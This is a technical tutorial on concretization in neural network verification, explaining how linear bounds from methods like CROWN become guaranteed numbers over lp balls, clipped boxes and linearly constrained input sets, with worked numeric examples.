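# Concretization: turning linear bounds on a neural network into numbers over a set of inputs

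## From a linear bound to a number

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Image classifiers are the standard example. An attacker can often make a classifier assign the wrong label by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Testing finds some of these changes but cannot show that none remain. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. Many verifiers first enclose the network's output between two linear functions of its input, then compute the worst value those functions take over the whole set. Researchers call the second stage concretization.

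Each problem at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The input condition defines S, the set of inputs the guarantee must cover. Usually S surrounds one clean input x₀. For example, it might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For a classifier, the output condition is that the predicted class stays the same. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score, so the natural quantity to study is the margin, which is the score of the correct class c minus the score of another class t. With ten classes there are nine margins, and if all nine are positive for every x in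 S, the classifier predicts c for every input in S.

Finding the smallest margin exactly is hard. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero and leave positive ones alone, finding the nearest misclassified input is an NP-complete problem, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, pointed out. They reported that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Solvers have improved since, but most verifiers still begin with something cheaper, a function that is certain to lie below the margin and is easy to minimise. A lower linear bound is such a function:

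margin(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in S.

Here a is the coefficient vector, with one entry per input coordinate, and b is a constant. An upper linear bound reverses the inequality. If the lower bound a·x + b is positive everywhere on S, so is the margin.

### Where the coefficients come from

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN, whose descendant α,β-CROWN took first place among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. These methods build the bound backwards from the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure plainly. The margin starts as an exact weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Each output is ReLU(z), where z ranges from l to u. If l is negative and u is positive, ReLU(z) lies below the line joining its two end points and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. (For z between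 −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75.) This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation. The method replaces an output with the lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with the upper line if its weight is negative, because a larger output then lowers the margin. The expression is now linear in the z values. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so multiplying by the weight matrix rewrites the expression in terms of those outputs. Repeating these steps back to the input leaves a single vector a and a constant b.

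From here on, take a and b as given. The running example is a lower bound on the margin of a classifier with four inputs, which the reader can picture as the brightness of four pixels:

g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 1, with clean input x₀ = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4).

At the clean input, g equals 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.7, so the correct class leads by at least 0.7 there. Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers g by 0.3, and brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. We still need to find how far g can fall when an attacker may pick any input in S.

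### Minimising over the input set

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the work behind the open-source library auto_LiRPA, stated this step in its general form. Given a lower linear bound with coefficients a and b, and an upper one with coefficients a′ and b′, both valid on S, the guaranteed numbers are

lower = minimum of a·x + b over x in S, upper = maximum of a′·x + b′ over x in S.

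Concretization means solving these two problems. The 2018 version of CROWN solved them for ℓp-norm balls, where the answer contains a dual norm of the vector a. Xu and colleagues left S general. Besides balls, they worked out the case where an attacker may swap a few words in a sentence for synonyms. They also treated the network's own weights as the input, so that S became a set of slightly altered networks.

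A standard object from convex geometry makes the problem uniform across all these sets. The support function of S is

h_S(a) = the largest value of a·x over x in S.

The upper number is then b′ + h_S(a′). Minimising a·x is the same as maximising (−a)·x and changing the sign, so the lower number is b − h_S(−a). It usually helps to separate the clean input from the change made to it. Write x = x₀ + δ, where δ ranges over a set D of allowed changes. Then

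lower = g(x₀) − h_D(−a).

In the running example this is 0.7 − h_D(−a), so the proof succeeds exactly when the worst allowed change lowers the bound by less than 0.7. The formula depends on the network only through a, b and the value at x₀, and on the attacker's options only through D. A verifier can therefore support a new kind of attack at this step by adding one routine that computes h_D.

Two rules make support functions easier to compute. Scaling D by a positive factor scales h_D by the same factor. If the attacker may combine any change from D with any change from another set E, the support function of the combined set is h_D + h_E, because the attacker can choose the worst change from each set independently.

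Many realistic sets are not convex. A list of permitted synonyms is a few isolated points. The set of images in which a sticker covers some part of the picture is not convex either, because averaging two of them can produce two half-transparent stickers. Non-convexity makes no difference when optimising a linear function, although it normally makes optimisation difficult. Let S be compact (closed and bounded, so that the minimum exists), and let conv S be its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it.

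1. S lies inside conv S, so the minimum of a·x over conv S is at most the minimum over S.
2. Any point y of conv S is a weighted average Σλᵢsᵢ of points of S, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so a·y = Σλᵢ(a·sᵢ), which is at least the smallest a·sᵢ and hence at least the minimum over S.

The two minima are therefore equal, and the same argument with the signs reversed covers the maximum. Suppose an attacker in the running example has three options: leave x₀ alone (g = 0.7), darken the first pixel by 0.1 (g = 0.4), or brighten the second by 0.1 (g = 0.5). The minimum is 0.4, and it is still 0.4 over the whole triangle with these three points as corners. Halfway between the last two, for example, g is 0.45. A verifier can use whichever of S and conv S is easier to handle and still get the exact answer.

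### Why the margin and not the scores

One could bound the two scores separately and check that the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for the other class. Zhang and colleagues first wrote their test this way but noted in a footnote that bounding the difference between the scores directly works better.

The reason is that the two worst cases may need different inputs. Suppose g arose as the difference of two bounds:

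- correct class: score at least 4x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1
- other class: score at most x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₄

If the attacker can change only the first pixel, by up to 0.2 in either direction, x₁ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest value of the first expression is 1.5, at x₁ = 0.3, and the highest value of the second is 1.8, at x₁ = 0.7. Subtracting the second value from the first gives −0.3, which is negative, so the proof fails. But this subtraction combines values from two different images, since x₁ cannot be both 0.3 and 0.7. Concretizing the difference g directly gives 0.1, at x₁ = 0.3, so the proof succeeds with the same information about the network.

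Bounding the margin directly also reduces the error from relaxing hidden neurons. The verifier subtracts the last layer's weights for class t from those for class c and starts the backward pass from the difference. A hidden neuron that feeds both scores equally then gets weight zero, so its relaxation error disappears from the bound. Bounding the scores separately counts that error twice, once in each score.

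This merging has become routine. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls it "elision of the last layer" and uses it with interval bound propagation (IBP), a much cruder method that passes only a lower and an upper number per neuron from layer to layer. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ tool that appends the output condition to the network as one more linear layer. To prove that y₁ is at most y₂, the tool bounds the single quantity y₁ − y₂. A linear layer needs no relaxation, so adding it loses no precision.

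### Once per neuron, and not just at the end

The backward pass needs a range from l to u for every hidden neuron, because the neuron's two lines depend on that range. These ranges are the hidden-layer bounds. The most precise common way to get them is to treat each hidden neuron as if it were the output, run a backward pass from it to the input, and concretize the result over S, once for l and once for u. Zhang and colleagues go through the network in order, since the ranges in one layer depend on the lines in the layers before it. For a network of 10,000 hidden neurons, this takes up to 20,000 concretizations before the margin can be bounded. In 2018 they reported a running time of about a minute on one CPU core for networks of more than 10,000 neurons. With m layers of n neurons each, the work grows as m²n³, compared with mn³ for only the pass that starts at the last layer.

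Xu and colleagues thought this took too much computation in many settings, particularly training, where the bounds must be recomputed constantly. Their alternative takes the hidden ranges from IBP and uses the backward pass only for the output. In its standard mode, Luna runs IBP first, then runs extra backward passes only for neurons whose input range includes zero. The other ReLUs need no approximation because their inputs are certain to be positive or certain to be negative, which makes them linear over their ranges.

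The shape of S therefore affects the result twice. It first determines the hidden ranges, which set the slopes of the lines and hence a and b, and it then determines how far g can fall. Zhang and colleagues noted that because the coefficients change with ε, no formula gives the largest radius ε at which the proof still works. They search for it by bisection, recomputing all the bounds at each trial value. Holding g fixed while S varies, as in the running example, is a good way to compare the sets, but a real verifier would produce a somewhat different g for each of them.

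The convex-hull fact also applies to the hidden ranges, so any claim that plain backward propagation proves for S holds on all of conv S. The first layer's ranges are the same over S and conv S, so the lines drawn there are valid for every input in conv S. The second layer's ranges then hold on conv S too, and so on up to the output. If a point in conv S but outside S fools the network, the method therefore cannot verify S, however exactly it concretizes, unless the verifier first splits S into pieces.

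### An exact minimum of a loose bound

Everything after this depends on keeping two kinds of error apart. Concretization can be exact, in the sense that (up to floating-point rounding) the number really is the minimum of a·x + b over S. The linear bound can still lie far below the margin. A very small network shows both at once. Let x run from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25.

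This equals 0.25 + 0.5|x|, so it is never below 0.25 and the prediction is safe. Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing the lower line under a ReLU gives a slope of 1 here, so the linear bound is 0.5x + 0.25. Its exact minimum is −0.25, at x = −1, so the proof fails. If the lower line has slope 0.5 instead, the bound is the constant 0.25 and the proof succeeds. The second stage is exact in both cases, so the failure comes from the choice of slope.

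A negative number therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists. More effort on the concretization wouldn't have helped in this case, because the line itself had to change. A refinement called α-CROWN changes the line by adjusting the slopes with gradient steps. Each step requires a new backward pass and a new concretization, which is one reason verifiers need concretization to be fast. Another remedy is branch-and-bound. Li and colleagues describe splitting a box-shaped S into smaller boxes, tens of thousands if necessary, because a straight line fits a curved function better over a short stretch.

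*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks measured by Euclidean distance, where CROWN-style methods have done poorly. Here too, the minimum over the input set has an exact closed formula, and the losses the paper identifies all arise in the hidden layers. By describing those layers more closely and keeping that formula, the new method raised verified accuracy (the share of test images with a completed proof) by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods on five small image classifiers.

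## Closed forms for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls

Most robustness guarantees cover a ball, meaning every input within some distance ε of the clean input x₀. The norm used to measure the change δ = x − x₀ determines which changes an attacker can make. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so in an ℓ∞ ball the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so in an ℓ1 ball the attacker can divide a total change of up to ε among the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. All three belong to the family ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p → ∞.

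Concretization has the same closed form for the whole family from p = 1 upwards:

lower = a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖q, upper = a′·x₀ + b′ + ε‖a′‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ‖a‖q is the dual norm of a, the largest value of a·y over all y with ‖y‖p ≤ 1. The exponent rule pairs p = ∞ with q = 1, p = 2 with q = 2, and p = 1 with q = ∞. An ℓ∞ attacker therefore lowers the bound by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and an ℓ1 attacker lowers it by ε times the largest absolute coefficient.

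Half of the proof is Hölder's inequality, |a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖q‖δ‖p, which holds for any two vectors. Since ‖δ‖p is at most ε, no allowed change can lower a·x by more than ε‖a‖q. This makes the lower number safe, but it could still be needlessly pessimistic. The other half of the proof gives an allowed change that reaches it:

- For ℓ∞, move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, δᵢ = −ε·sign(aᵢ). Coordinate i contributes −ε|aᵢ|, and the total is −ε‖a‖₁.
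- For ℓ2, take a step of length ε straight along −a, so δ = −εa/‖a‖₂. Because a·a = ‖a‖₂², the total is −ε‖a‖₂.
- For ℓ1, spend the whole budget on the coordinate k with the largest |aₖ|, so δₖ = −ε·sign(aₖ) and every other entry is zero. The total is −ε|aₖ| = −ε‖a‖∞.

For 1 < p < ∞ and a ≠ 0, the change is δᵢ = −ε·sign(aᵢ)|aᵢ|^(q−1)/‖a‖q^(q−1). Setting q to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 change, and as q grows the change concentrates on the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value.

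In the running example a = (3, −2, 1, −0.5) and g(x₀) = 0.7. With ε = 0.1 the results are:

| Ball | Dual norm of a | Worst change δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | √14.25 ≈ 3.775 | (−0.079, 0.053, −0.026, 0.013) | 0.7 − 0.3775 = 0.3225 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ row is easy to check by hand. At the worst input, (0.4, 1.0, 0.1, 0.5), g is 1.2 − 2 + 0.1 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.05. All three proofs succeed, though the ℓ∞ proof does so narrowly. The second pixel is already at full brightness at this input, so any larger ε would push it outside the valid range, which the plain ball formula does not enforce. The three results are ordered this way because, at equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball.

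The formula requires p ≥ 1. Xu and colleagues give it for every p above zero, but below 1 the exponent rule produces a negative q (for example, q = −1 when p = 0.5). For p between 0 and 1, the "ball" is a non-convex set whose convex hull is the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, so by the convex-hull fact the decrease is ε‖a‖∞, as for ℓ1.

### Three routes to the same formula

The norm term entered neural network verification through linear programming. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) relaxed each ReLU so that finding the smallest possible margin became a linear program. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would have taken too long. But every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter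 showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a point. The resulting bound contains the term −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, where ν̂₁ is the vector the backward pass produces at the input. It equals −a, where a is the coefficient vector, so the two have the same norm. They worked with ℓ∞ balls, but noted that other ℓp balls only require replacing the ℓ1 norm with the matching dual norm.

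Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the formula without duality theory in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, bounds each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), substitutes the lines layer by layer and then optimises the resulting linear function over the ball. Wong and Kolter's dual problem has one free number per undecided neuron. Weng and colleagues pointed out that when Wong and Kolter fixed this number at u/(u − l), they obtained the same procedure as Fast-Lin for the layer-by-layer bounds. Because the two lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds on a neuron share one coefficient vector and differ only in the constant, so one norm calculation is enough for both.

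CROWN dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. The lower and upper bounds then have different coefficient vectors, so each needs its own norm. Corollary 3.3 of Zhang and colleagues is the closed form at the top of this section, stated for any p ≥ 1 and any activation function that two lines can enclose. Their proof substitutes y = (x − x₀)/ε, which turns the ball of radius ε around x₀ into the unit ball around zero. Factoring out ε leaves the definition of the dual norm.

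Using a formula instead of a solver was much faster. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a linear programming method on a two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer. The linear programming method took 20.8 seconds per image for ℓ∞, 195 seconds for ℓ2 and 48.1 seconds for ℓ1. Fast-Lin took between 0.13 and 0.16 seconds per image, and its running time hardly depended on the norm. Its certified radius was 9% to 16% smaller because it fixes one pair of lines for each neuron, while the solver could use the whole relaxation.

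### Why the radius needs a search

The closed form does not by itself give the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof works, because g is guaranteed to stay below the margin only inside the ball for which the relaxations were computed. In the running example, a and b came from relaxations computed for ε = 0.1. Setting g(x₀) − ε‖a‖q to zero gives ε = g(x₀)/‖a‖q, which is 0.108 for ℓ∞, 0.185 for ℓ2 and 0.233 for ℓ1, but the guarantee on g does not extend to these larger radii.

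The hidden-layer bounds are the reason. A first-layer neuron is exactly linear in the input before its ReLU, so the closed form gives its exact range. If g were such a neuron, its range under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.1 would be 0.05 to 1.35, so it would always be active and need no relaxation. At ε = 0.12 the range would be −0.08 to 1.48, and the verifier would have to replace the ReLU with two lines. Under ℓ2 or ℓ1 at the same ε, the neuron would still always be active. Such differences affect the bounds of every later layer.

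An example with one ReLU shows how far off a frozen formula can be. Let the margin be f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x), with a single input x and x₀ = −0.2.

- At ε = 0.1, x runs from −0.3 to −0.1. The ReLU is always zero, so the linear bound is the constant 0.5 with coefficient 0. Dividing 0.5 by 0 would suggest that no change of any size can alter the prediction.
- At ε = 0.6, x runs from −0.8 to 0.4. The upper line has slope 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, and the linear bound becomes 0.5 − (x + 0.8)/3. Its coefficient is now −1/3, its value at x₀ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.3 − 0.6/3 = 0.1.

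So ε multiplies the norm and also affects the coefficients and the constant. The true radius here is 0.7, since f reaches zero at x = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues therefore need a binary search, as Weng and colleagues did before them. Narrowing the gap between the largest success and the smallest failure from 1 to about 0.001 takes ten rounds, each with a full set of backward passes.

The division is still useful, because a linear bound that is valid on a ball is valid on every smaller ball with the same centre, so a failed attempt can still certify a smaller radius. At ε = 0.8 the bound in the small example is 0.5 − 0.375(x + 1), which equals 0.2 at x₀. Its minimum over the ball is −0.1, so the proof fails. But 0.2/0.375 = 0.533, so the same bound certifies every radius below 0.533 with no further passes, and the search can continue between 0.533 and 0.8. Weng and colleagues' other algorithm,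 Fast-Lip, uses the same kind of division. It bounds how large each entry of the margin's gradient can become anywhere in the ball, takes the dual norm L of those bounds, and certifies the smaller of margin(x₀)/L and ε. The radius is capped at ε because the gradient bounds hold only inside the ball.

Wong and Kolter instead use Newton's method to find the ε at which their certificate, which they describe as monotone in ε, reaches zero. The method uses the derivative of the bound with respect to ε and needed five or six steps per image. CROWN's adaptive rule is less smooth because it chooses slope 1 or slope 0 for a ReLU's lower line according to whether u or |l| is larger. The slope for a neuron deep in the network can therefore switch abruptly as ε grows, and the bound may jump. Binary search could then miss the largest radius at which the proof works, but any radius it returns is still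 sound because a success at one ε covers every smaller ball.

### The gradient is the worst perturbation

Verifiers that tune their relaxations, and training methods that push a network towards provable robustness, both need the derivative of the lower bound. Let δ* be the worst change to the input, so that −ε‖a‖q = a·δ*. If a changes by a small amount Δ, then to first order δ* is still the worst change, so the norm term changes by Δ·δ* and its gradient with respect to a is δ*. For the ℓ∞ ball, for example, the derivative of −ε|aᵢ| is −ε·sign(aᵢ), which is coordinate i of δ*. The gradient of a·x₀ is x₀, so the gradient of the whole bound with respect to a is x₀ + δ*, the worst input.

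In the running example, the three gradients of the norm term are the three rows of changes in the table above. The ℓ∞ gradient is dense, with an entry of size ε for every non-zero coefficient, however small. The ℓ2 gradient is also dense, but its entries are proportional to the coefficients. The ℓ1 gradient is one-hot, and its non-zero entry is at the coefficient largest in absolute value. Shrinking the second coefficient from −2 to −1.9 raises the ℓ∞ bound's norm term by 0.01 and the ℓ2 one by about 0.005, but leaves the ℓ1 one unchanged. The ℓ1 term depends only on the first coefficient until that shrinks to 2, where it ties with the second and the gradient has no unique value.

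In certified training, which minimises a loss computed from the guaranteed bounds, these gradients act like familiar penalties on model weights. Wong and Kolter recall that, for linear classifiers, robustness to ℓ∞ changes amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. In a deep network the penalty falls on a, which depends on all the weights, so a one-hot gradient on a can still reach most of the network. In the first layer of a fully connected network, the final norm term gives a direct gradient only to the weights attached to the pixel with the largest coefficient, but it also reaches the layers above. The norm terms in the hidden-layer bounds spread the gradient further, since the pixel with the largest coefficient often differs from neuron to neuron.

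That reasoning suggests ℓ1 bounds might be slower or less stable to optimise, but it doesn't show how much this matters in practice. Wong and Kolter showed that gradient-based training through the closed form works for ℓ∞. They kept every step differentiable, including the calculation of the hidden ranges, and used a standard optimiser. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained convolutional network misclassified 1.07% of test images, and at ε = 0.1 their bound certified none of them. Training on the bound raised the ordinary error to 1.80% but left only 5.82% of images without a certificate. The typical certified radius of correctly classified images rose from around 0.007 to 0.1, the value used in training. Xu and colleagues later trained much larger image classifiers through differentiable bounds, also against ℓ∞ changes. Neither set of image experiments varies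 only the norm, so neither can separate the effect of a dense gradient from that of a one-hot gradient.

### Several inputs at once

A network may have more than one uncertain input, such as two cameras, or an image together with a reading from another sensor. Xu and colleagues handle this by letting the backward pass end at every uncertain input, with a separate coefficient vector aₖ for each. If each input varies within its own ball, of radius εₖ and with its own norm, the lower bound is

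lower = g(x₀) − Σₖ εₖ‖aₖ‖qₖ,

where x₀ now stands for all the clean inputs together. The worst cases simply add, by the rule for combining support functions. The ℓ∞ formula is itself an instance of this rule, with each pixel as a separate input that may move by ε.

For other norms, the bound depends on whether the budgets are separate or shared. Suppose the first two pixels of the running example come from one camera and the last two from another, and each camera's image may change by up to 0.1 in ℓ2 norm. The norms of the two parts of a are √13 ≈ 3.606 and √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so the bound is 0.7 − 0.1 × 4.724 ≈ 0.228. With one shared ℓ2 budget of 0.1, it was 0.3225. Treating a shared budget as two separate full budgets is sound, since it only gives the attacker more freedom, but it lowers the bound by almost 0.1 here.

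Xu and colleagues treat a network's weights as inputs in the same sense. In the simplest case, the weights of a single linear layer vary while the image stays fixed, so the image becomes the coefficient vector for the weights. If g were such a layer, with weights a that can move by up to 0.1 in ℓ2 norm, its output could fall by 0.1 × ‖x₀‖₂ ≈ 0.112, from 0.7 to 0.588.

When the image and the weights both vary, their product is not linear. If the weights change by η and the image by δ, the output changes by a·δ + η·x₀ + η·δ. The sum rule covers the first two terms, but η·δ needs a separate bound. With both ℓ2 radii at 0.1, η·δ is at least −0.01, so the guaranteed lower bound on the output is about 0.7 − 0.3775 − 0.112 − 0.01 ≈ 0.20. In a deep network, the verifier bounds such products above and below with linear functions, much as it does a ReLU, before it adds up the norm terms.

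Xu and colleagues used weight bounds to train for a flat loss surface, where small changes to the weights cannot raise the training loss by much. They let all the weights of a small three-layer classifier vary together within one ℓ2 ball and minimised the guaranteed upper bound on the loss over that ball. With only 1% or 10% of the training images from MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing, test accuracy tended to be higher than with ordinary training, most clearly when the batches were very large. Some researchers believe that flat minima generalise better. The result fits that idea, but Xu and colleagues could not rule out that the gain came from a side effect of the new objective. auto_LiRPA's documentation, *Examples*, includes a script for this kind of training. By default, the script uses the scheme that needs less computation, with IBP ranges in the hidden layers.

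## Boxes, clipped balls and linear constraints

The ball formulas let every coordinate move equally far in both directions. Real inputs usually have tighter and less regular limits. A pixel's brightness cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, and a vehicle's position and speed sensors have errors of different sizes. The simplest set that respects such limits is a box, which gives each coordinate its own lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ. Moving one coordinate never restricts another, so the worst input takes the lower limit wherever the coefficient is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

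lower = b + Σ aᵢlᵢ (over i with aᵢ > 0) + Σ aᵢuᵢ (over i with aᵢ < 0).

The upper number swaps the limits. An equivalent form uses the centre m = (l + u)/2 and the radii r = (u − l)/2:

lower = a·m + b − Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove it with the same rescaling as for a ball, but with a separate radius for each coordinate. With equal radii ε, the last term is ε‖a‖₁. A coordinate that cannot change has radius zero and adds nothing to this term.

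Clipping an ℓ∞ ball to the valid pixel range leaves a box with lᵢ = max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) and uᵢ = min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε). In the running example with ε = 0.11, the plain ball formula gives 0.7 − 0.11 × 6.5 = −0.015, so the proof fails. But the second pixel, which starts at 0.9, can only brighten by 0.1. The clipped box has centre (0.5, 0.895, 0.2, 0.4) and radii (0.11, 0.105, 0.11, 0.11), so the bound is 0.71 − 0.705 = 0.005 and the proof succeeds. The effect can be larger in images with many pixels at exactly 0 or 1, such as scanned digits on a black background. A black pixel cannot get darker, yet the plain formula subtracts ε|aᵢ| for every black pixel with a positive coefficient.

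### Cutting an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball to the valid range

When the box cuts off part of an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball, the dual-norm formula no longer gives the exact minimum. In the running example with ε = 0.8, the plain ℓ1 formula gives 0.7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.7. An attacker could reach that value only by lowering the first pixel from 0.5 to −0.3, but pixel values cannot be negative.

The exact answer depends on the room wᵢ, the distance coordinate i can move in the direction that lowers g before it hits a limit. That distance is x₀ᵢ if aᵢ is positive and 1 − x₀ᵢ if aᵢ is negative. Each unit of ℓ1 budget spent on coordinate i lowers g by |aᵢ|, so the attacker should fill the coordinates in decreasing order of |aᵢ| until the budget runs out. Any other plan could improve, or at least do no worse, by shifting budget to a coordinate with a larger coefficient and some room left. In the running example the rooms are 0.5,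 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6:

- Lowering pixel 1 by 0.5 takes 1.5 off the bound and leaves a budget of 0.3.
- Raising pixel 2 by 0.1 takes off another 0.2 and leaves 0.2.
- Lowering pixel 3 by 0.2 takes off another 0.2 and uses up the budget.

The total is 1.9, so the lower bound is −1.2. The upper bound needs a separate calculation because the clipped set is not symmetric about x₀. The function g can rise by 2.1.

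We can check the answer by writing a as the sum of (1, −1, 1, −0.5) and (2, −1, 0, 0), then bounding the first part over the ball and the second over the pixel box. The ball part can fall by at most 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the box part by at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. So no valid change can lower g by more than 1.9, which the greedy plan achieves. Any other split also gives a valid bound, but it may be weaker. Putting all of a in the ball part gives a lower bound of −1.7 on g, and putting all of it in the box part gives −1.5. For convex sets, under mild conditions, the best split gives the exact minimum over the intersection. The linear constraints below use the same idea.

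The greedy rule is Proposition 2.2 of *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), which uses it for attacks. The printed proposition lists the coordinates in the wrong order, with the smallest coefficients first. Croce and Hein list typical budgets for image classifiers as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, which explains why clipping matters most for ℓ1. A colour photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, but the plain ℓ1 formula would let an attacker change one of them by 12. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and coefficients of equal size, the attacker changes each value by only about 0.009.

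For a clean image drawn uniformly at random, Croce and Hein prove that the worst ℓ1 perturbation changes at least 18.5 coordinates on average at ε = 12. They report that the actual average exceeds 2ε for realistic budgets, which is 24 at ε = 12. A coordinate can move one half on average before it reaches the edge of the box, so using up a budget of ε takes about 2ε coordinates. Earlier ℓ1 attacks handled the box only approximately and could not reach some valid images, so earlier work overestimated the robustness of its classifiers.

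A verifier that ignores the box is still sound, because its proof covers all valid images as well as impossible ones, but it may fail to prove a property that holds for every valid image. How loose its bound is depends on the coefficients. If a few dozen of the largest are nearly equal, spreading the budget over them lowers g almost as much as using it all on one. But if one coefficient is 10 and all the others are 1, then at ε = 12 the plain formula subtracts 120, while a valid change can lower g by at most 10 + 11 = 21.

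The closed form from Zhang and colleagues has no term for the pixel range. Two verifiers can therefore report different ℓ1 results for the same network just because only one clips the ball to that range, so it's worth checking whether each one clips before comparing their results.

For an ℓ2 ball, let sᵢ be the distance coordinate i moves in its harmful direction. The attacker wants the largest Σ|aᵢ|sᵢ with 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ wᵢ and Σsᵢ² ≤ ε². Charging a price of μsᵢ²/2 for each move separates the coordinates, and the best move for each one is

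sᵢ = min(|aᵢ|/μ, wᵢ).

A single number μ, called a multiplier, therefore determines the whole change. The moves shrink as μ grows, so bisection can find the value at which Σsᵢ² equals ε². (If Σwᵢ² is already at most ε², every coordinate goes to its limit and the box formula applies.)

At ε = 0.5, the plain ℓ2 change would brighten the second pixel by 0.265, but that pixel can only increase by 0.1. Fixing its move at 0.1 leaves 0.24 of the squared budget of 0.25 for the other three pixels, whose squared coefficients sum to 10.25. This gives 1/μ = √(0.24/10.25) ≈ 0.153 and moves of 0.459, 0.1, 0.153 and 0.077, all within their limits. These moves lower the linear function by 1.77, so the bound is −1.07, compared with −1.19 for the whole ball.

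A program that stops the search early has to be careful about which number it returns. At μ = 7 the moves use less than the full budget and bring g down to −0.96. That is the value at one valid input and lies above the true minimum, so it would be unsafe as a lower bound. The safe number comes from adding up the priced problems:

fall ≤ με²/2 + Σ max(|aᵢ|s − μs²/2), with each maximum taken over s from 0 to wᵢ.

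This holds for every positive μ. At μ = 7 the bound is about −1.072, so stopping early barely loosens it in this example.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that the convex hull of all images that differ from x₀ in at most a fixed number of pixels is an unevenly scaled ℓ1-like ball intersected with a box.

### Adding a linear constraint

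Sometimes the user knows more about the input than a range for each coordinate. Suppose each pixel in the running example can change by at most 0.1, and the combined brightness of pixels 1 and 3 cannot fall, so δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 0. Without this constraint, the worst change darkens both pixels and the bound is 0.05. The constraint rules out that change by restricting the box to a half-space, the points on one side of a plane, but the box formula cannot use the constraint.

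The Lagrangian dual can. To handle a constraint c·x ≥ d on top of a set S, choose a multiplier β ≥ 0 and compute

D(β) = b + βd + minimum of (a − βc)·x over x in S.

This is an ordinary concretization over S with a modified coefficient vector. It is a valid lower bound for every non-negative β. At any allowed x, c·x − d is at least zero, so subtracting β(c·x − d) from g(x) cannot raise it. Taking the minimum over all of S, including points that break the constraint, cannot raise the result either. With a negative β, the subtraction could raise g(x) and produce a false proof.

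In the example, the modified coefficients are (3 − β, −2, 1 − β, −0.5), and the bound becomes

D(β) = 0.7 − 0.1(|3 − β| + 2 + |1 − β| + 0.5).

At β = 0 the bound is 0.05, the same as without the constraint. It rises to 0.15 at β = 0.5, stays at 0.25 from β = 1 to β = 3, and then falls. At β = 5 it is −0.15, which is still valid but worse than ignoring the constraint. The best bound, 0.25, is exact because δ = (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) satisfies the constraint and gives g = 0.25.

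Zhou and colleagues show that the best β for a box can always be found without iterative search. D is concave and piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where one of the modified coefficients crosses zero, here at β = 1 and β = 3. Sorting these breakpoints and finding where the slope stops being positive gives the exact maximum in O(n log n) time for n inputs. This is the continuous knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a bag with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. The greedy rule for a clipped ℓ1 ball solves a problem of the same type.

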